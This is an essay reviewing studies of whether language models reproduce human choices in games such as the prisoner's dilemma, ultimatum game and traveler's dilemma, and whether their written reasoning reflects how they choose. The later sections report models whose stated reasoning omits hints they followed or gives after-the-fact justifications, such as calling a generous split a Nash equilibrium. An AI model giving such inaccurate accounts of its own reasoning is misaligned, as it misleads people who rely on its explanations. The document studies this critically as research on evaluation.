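A model can match people in one famous game by recalling how people played it. Recall is a much weaker explanation if the model matches them across hundreds of payoff settings, since most of those results aren't in any textbook. The model would need some general way of turning payoffs into choices. If it also predicted how people would play games that nobody had tried, its method would have to resemble theirs, at least in the choices it produced.

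### Agreement across 121 games

Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) tried to show this kind of agreement in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*. They started from an experiment in which more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona played one-shot games, choosing in each to cooperate or defect. Each player got 10 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one cooperated, the cooperator got S points, from 0 to 10, and the defector got T points, from 5 to 15. The combinations of S and T make 121 games, including many versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

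Three small open models played each game 20 times, with the options labeled A and B:

| Player | Average cooperation | Correlation with people | Correlation with equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 0.78 | |

Llama predicted people's choices better than the equilibrium did, which is an achievement for a small model. But the equilibrium's predictions already correlate with people's choices at 0.78. A fairly high correlation is easy to reach because any player who responds sensibly to the payoffs will tend to cooperate in the same games as people.

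The researchers also adjusted their method while they could compare the results with the human ones. They rewrote the prompts until the answers looked plausible and added steps to how they collected answers. When they asked Llama for just a letter, its choices looked almost random. Its choices looked most like people's after the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning and used a second model to discard answers with logical errors, although nobody had discarded the festival visitors' mistakes. The same procedure didn't make Qwen or Mistral match people as well, so it can't fully explain Llama's success, but Llama was also the closest match of the three models.

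Predictions for new games avoid this problem. Cera Palatsi and colleagues extended S and T to cover 320 more games and preregistered the design of a future human experiment. They argue correctly that Llama can't have memorized results for games that people had never played, but without human results, its choices can't yet be compared with people's. They also argue that the three models differ too much to be retrieving the same stored results, but models with different training could recall different things.

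Even a perfect match might not show much strategic reasoning, because the people may not have done much of it. The team that ran the festival experiment sorted the players by the rule that best described their choices:

- 20% cooperated if mutual cooperation paid more than T.
- 21% cooperated if S was more than 5, the payoff for mutual defection.
- 30% cooperated if S was at least as large as T.
- 17% always cooperated.
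- 12% followed no clear rule.

If the last group chose at random, this mixture would produce 23% cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and about 47% across all 121 games, close to the 48% in the experiment. None of the rules requires more than comparing two payoffs. The largest group of people followed the rule of cooperating when S was at least as large as T, and Llama also cooperated most in those games. Llama may therefore resemble people because both use shortcuts, which would be human-like but wouldn't involve much thought about the other player.

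### When an average matches and the players don't

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, gave six models the instructions from human experiments on the prisoner's dilemma and rock-paper-scissors. In the prisoner's dilemma, they varied how long the game would last. These are the cooperation rates:

| Player | Exactly one round | 0% chance of another round | 75% chance of another round |
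|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 9% | 38% |
| Average of the six models | 16% | 33% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 31% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13% | 3% | 14% |
| Claude 3.5 | 38% | 100% | 99% |
| o1 | 0% | 3% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Claude 3.7 | 25% | 63% | 66% |

In the last column, the models' average is almost identical to people's, but it combines one model that nearly always cooperated with two that almost never did. The first two columns show results for the same game described in different words. People treated both descriptions alike, while Claude 3.5 went from 38% to 100%.

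The rock-paper-scissors results show a similar problem. People and models both chose the three moves about equally often overall, but this similarity hid a large difference in how well they adapted. The difference appeared when they then played 50 rounds against each of two simple programs. One program usually repeated a winning move and, after a loss, switched to the move that would have beaten its last one. The other usually repeated a losing move and, after a win, switched to the move that its last one would have beaten. People beat the first program by an average of 2.0 wins and the second by 6.4. The models beat the first by 4.5 wins but lost to the second by 6.4.

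A model's average can also look human because it combines very high and very low answers. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models divide sums of 10 to 10,000 dollars in the ultimatum game. People usually offer 40% to 50%, and Llama 3.3 70B offered 44% on average. But with 10 dollars at stake and an AI as the other player, they estimate that it offered about 92% when it played for itself and 20% when it advised a person.

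Araujo and Uhlig describe three modes of response: maximizing one's own payoff, splitting fairly as people do, and giving away more than half. The same model could show different modes depending on the stake and who was playing. Average offers ranged from 7.5% for GPT-5 mini to 68% for the smallest Llama model.

Foster's matching pennies experiment has an even simpler example. When the two prizes for matching were equal, Gemma 4 chose each option exactly half the time overall, as the equilibrium requires. This happened because it chose the first-listed option in all 1,440 replies, and Foster had listed each option first in half of the prompts.

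Results for the same model can also change with the experiment. Of Cera Palatsi's three models, Qwen 2.5 7B was the closest to the equilibrium, which in the prisoner's dilemma means defecting. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, it cooperated in all 100 rounds, whether or not its partner changed. That study used a repeated game and asked for a single letter, and either difference could have affected the result. In the human experiment used for comparison, people cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and only 29% with changing ones, but Llama 3.1 8B, which matched people best in the one-shot games, cooperated more when its partner changed.

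*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviewed 15 studies that compared models with people in strategic games. Within each type of game, most differences were in a consistent direction. Models tended to share money more equally than people, cooperate more and choose closer to the equilibrium in guessing games, but they were worse at coordinating. Teo could rarely extract the size of the difference from the published abstracts. One exception was a prisoner's dilemma in which GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%.

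Teo's explanation is that models retrieve the textbook solution to a well-known game, while people can't do the full calculation and deviate from that solution in systematic ways. This fits the guessing games but not the prisoner's dilemma, where the textbook solution is to defect and GPT-3.5 was further from it than people were. In the traveler's dilemma, Teo's explanation predicts that a model that knows the game will make the equilibrium claim at every penalty. If such a model's claims changed with the penalty, that would be evidence against the explanation, although the model might still be recalling the human experiment instead of the textbook solution.

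### What post-training does

Some of this variation comes from post-training. For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. They measured the probability each model gave to the participants' actual responses.

Base models nearly always did better than the assistants built from them. The differences were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. But the gap has grown from 0.02 in the Qwen2 generation to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models have improved. Describing the participant's age, nationality and other characteristics in the prompt barely changed how well the models predicted individual people.

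One possible reason for the assistants' lower scores is that they are too sure of their answers. If 60% of people choose an option, a model that gives it a 90% probability scores worse on this measure than one that gives it 50%. But Binz and colleagues found that the assistants' top choices also matched people's less often than the base models' did, which overconfidence alone would not explain.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found settings where post-training helps. They compared up to 120 pairs of base and post-trained models by how closely each model's predicted probabilities correlated with people's choices. The counts below are the number of comparisons that each type won:

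| Setting | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Games with several rounds, all decisions | 213 | 22 |
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| One-shot games with two options | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Shapira and colleagues think post-training shifts predictions toward what people ought to do. In their one-shot games, people's choices correlated with the equilibrium at 0.62, so that shift would improve the predictions. Over several rounds, people retaliate, return favors and bluff, and the base models predict this behavior better than the post-trained models do.

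The traveler's dilemma is often a one-shot game, but people's claims are close to the equilibrium only when the penalty is large. If post-training pulls a model's predictions toward the equilibrium, it should make them more accurate at a high penalty and less accurate at a low one, so the model would underestimate the effect of the penalty. Post-training may not pull in that direction here, since it raised claims in *COOPSHIFT*, but that study used repeated play and looked at the models' own choices instead of their predictions about people.

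The two papers also use different measures. A correlation can be high if a model ranks situations correctly, even if its probabilities are too extreme, while the measure Binz and colleagues used penalizes overconfidence. A post-trained model could therefore do better on one measure and worse on the other with the same data.

Some models are exceptions to the general pattern. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, a model trained further on human choices, predicted people's choices better than its base model by 0.28 standard deviations in experiments it hadn't trained on. In *HumanDec* (2026), a study of how people classify images, two models post-trained for decision-making also matched people better than their base versions. One of them kept its advantage when the researchers removed the visual content, so part of its agreement with people didn't depend on the pictures. The same check would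 be useful in the traveler's dilemma. If a model's claims still matched people's after the penalty was deleted from the prompt, the match wouldn't be evidence that the model had used the penalty.

Benchmark reports that call "Llama" or "Qwen" human-like therefore need to specify whether the model is a base model or an assistant, and whether it reasons before it answers. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) found that Llama-3-70B cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma when they asked only for its choice. When it reasoned step by step first, it almost always defected. A benchmark that averaged the two conditions would report a cooperation rate of about 50%, which doesn't describe the model's behavior in either condition.

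A model might predict exactly how people's claims are distributed and still give the most common one every time, so the spread of answers also needs separate treatment. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) notes that in earlier research, more capable models gave more uniform answers. Foster asked models to choose between two options with given probabilities, such as one-third and two-thirds. Without a random number generator, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always chose the likelier option.

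### From models back to people

Roberts and colleagues drew a conclusion in the other direction, from models to people. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Solar and Mistral don't clearly prefer 99 to 100 when the penalty is small, but they lean toward 99 when it is large.
2. They learned this behavior from text that people wrote.
3. People therefore probably have the same uncertainty about 99 and 100 at a small penalty.
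4. That uncertainty stops them from eliminating 100, so the chain of reasoning that leads down to 2 never starts.

The last step is the theory of fuzzy weak dominance. Roberts and colleagues state the conclusion cautiously, writing that the models' behavior "suggests this may hold for humans as well", but they also list it among the paper's contributions as evidence for the theory.

The argument can become circular at the second step. If a model tends to make lower claims when the penalty is large because its training data included reports that people do, its behavior repeats a result the theory was designed to explain, so it isn't new evidence for the theory. Roberts published the theory in 2021, two years before Mistral and Solar came out, so their training data may have included the explanation too.

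Evidence favors one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. People's claims might fall as the penalty rises because of uncertainty about dominated options or because of caution about losing money. The published results would be the same in either case, and so would the behavior of a model that had learned from them. Observing the model therefore wouldn't change the odds between the two explanations.

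Roberts and colleagues could reply that the published experiments mostly record what people claimed and don't measure how strongly people prefer 99 to 100. The models' ratings of those two claims would then be new, learned from how people write about choices in general. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of copying. However, comparing payoffs could also have produced those ratings, and would do so in any system that favors larger payments, whatever people are like.

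A model can serve as a measuring instrument even if nobody knows how it works. If it has a record of predicting people's choices in experiments it hasn't seen, its choices are some evidence of what people will do in the next one. Centaur has the beginnings of such a record. Solar and Mistral had none for this game, and two claims at two penalties are too few to establish one.

Even a language model that reliably reproduced human choices would mainly show what people choose, while the hypothesis is about why they choose it. Several rival accounts of human play predict that claims fall as the penalty rises. A model could still help researchers find a variant of the game for which these accounts predict different claims. Researchers could then run that variant with people, and the results would provide the evidence for or against the hypothesis.

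### Can a model's written reasoning settle it?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not show whether they reasoned or recalled. *This human study did not involve human subjects* describes a well-known study of simulated subjects in which reading the models' explanations was one of the checks. Araujo and Uhlig also used explanations to argue that copying from the experimental literature played little or no role in their results, but they warn in the same paper that a stated reason doesn't reliably show how the model arrived at its offer. Some of their models called a generous split a Nash equilibrium, or justified it with tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games, even though the game had only one round.

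Research on other tasks supports the warning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarizes experiments in which models often followed a hint in the prompt without mentioning it in their reasoning. Models can also keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. But written reasoning tends to be more faithful to the real process when the model can't do the task without it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports earlier evidence that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the reasoning's structure, so a good result on arithmetic wouldn't carry over to games.

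This suggests that a model's stated reasoning in the traveler's dilemma is more trustworthy when the range and penalty are unusual and the model has to calculate. In Basu's original version, a model could produce 2 or 97 without calculating, and its stated reasoning might be an explanation added afterward.

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its choice by changing that reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls reasoning necessary if altering it changes the answer. Suppose a model writes that the other traveler will probably claim about 95, and then claims 94. A researcher could replace 95 with 40 in the model's text and let the model continue from there. If the model still claimed 94, the stated belief probably had no effect on the claim.

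*Position* (2026) describes another test, in which researchers change the factor that was decisive according to the model's explanation. If the explanation for a claim of 60 is that the penalty was high, the model's claim should rise when researchers lower the penalty and keep everything else the same. This test would detect an explanation that cites the penalty when the penalty had no effect on the claim.

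Neither test fully separates reasoning from recall. A model could write out the elimination argument from 100 down to 2, base its answer on every step, and still be reciting a published proof. Its written reasoning would be faithful, since it led to the answer, but the model wouldn't have had to work anything out. The same is true of a model that recalls that people claim less at high penalties and cites this in its written reasoning. The tests are therefore most useful in disguised and altered games, where a recited argument would often lead to the wrong claim.

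Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that removing the game's name or rescaling the payoffs didn't end the larger models' constant cooperation, but replacing the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels did. They also looked inside the smaller Llama-3-8B, which can provide evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes, and found a pattern of internal activity that tracked cooperation. By adjusting the pattern's strength at one point in the network, they could move the model from certain defection to almost certain cooperation.

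A similar study of the traveler's dilemma could look for activity in the model that tracks the size of the penalty, then alter that activity without changing the prompt. If the claims changed as they do when the written penalty changes, the model would be using the penalty to choose its claim. Researchers could then repeat the test in a disguised game, without the airline and the luggage, to see whether the same activity still controlled the claim.
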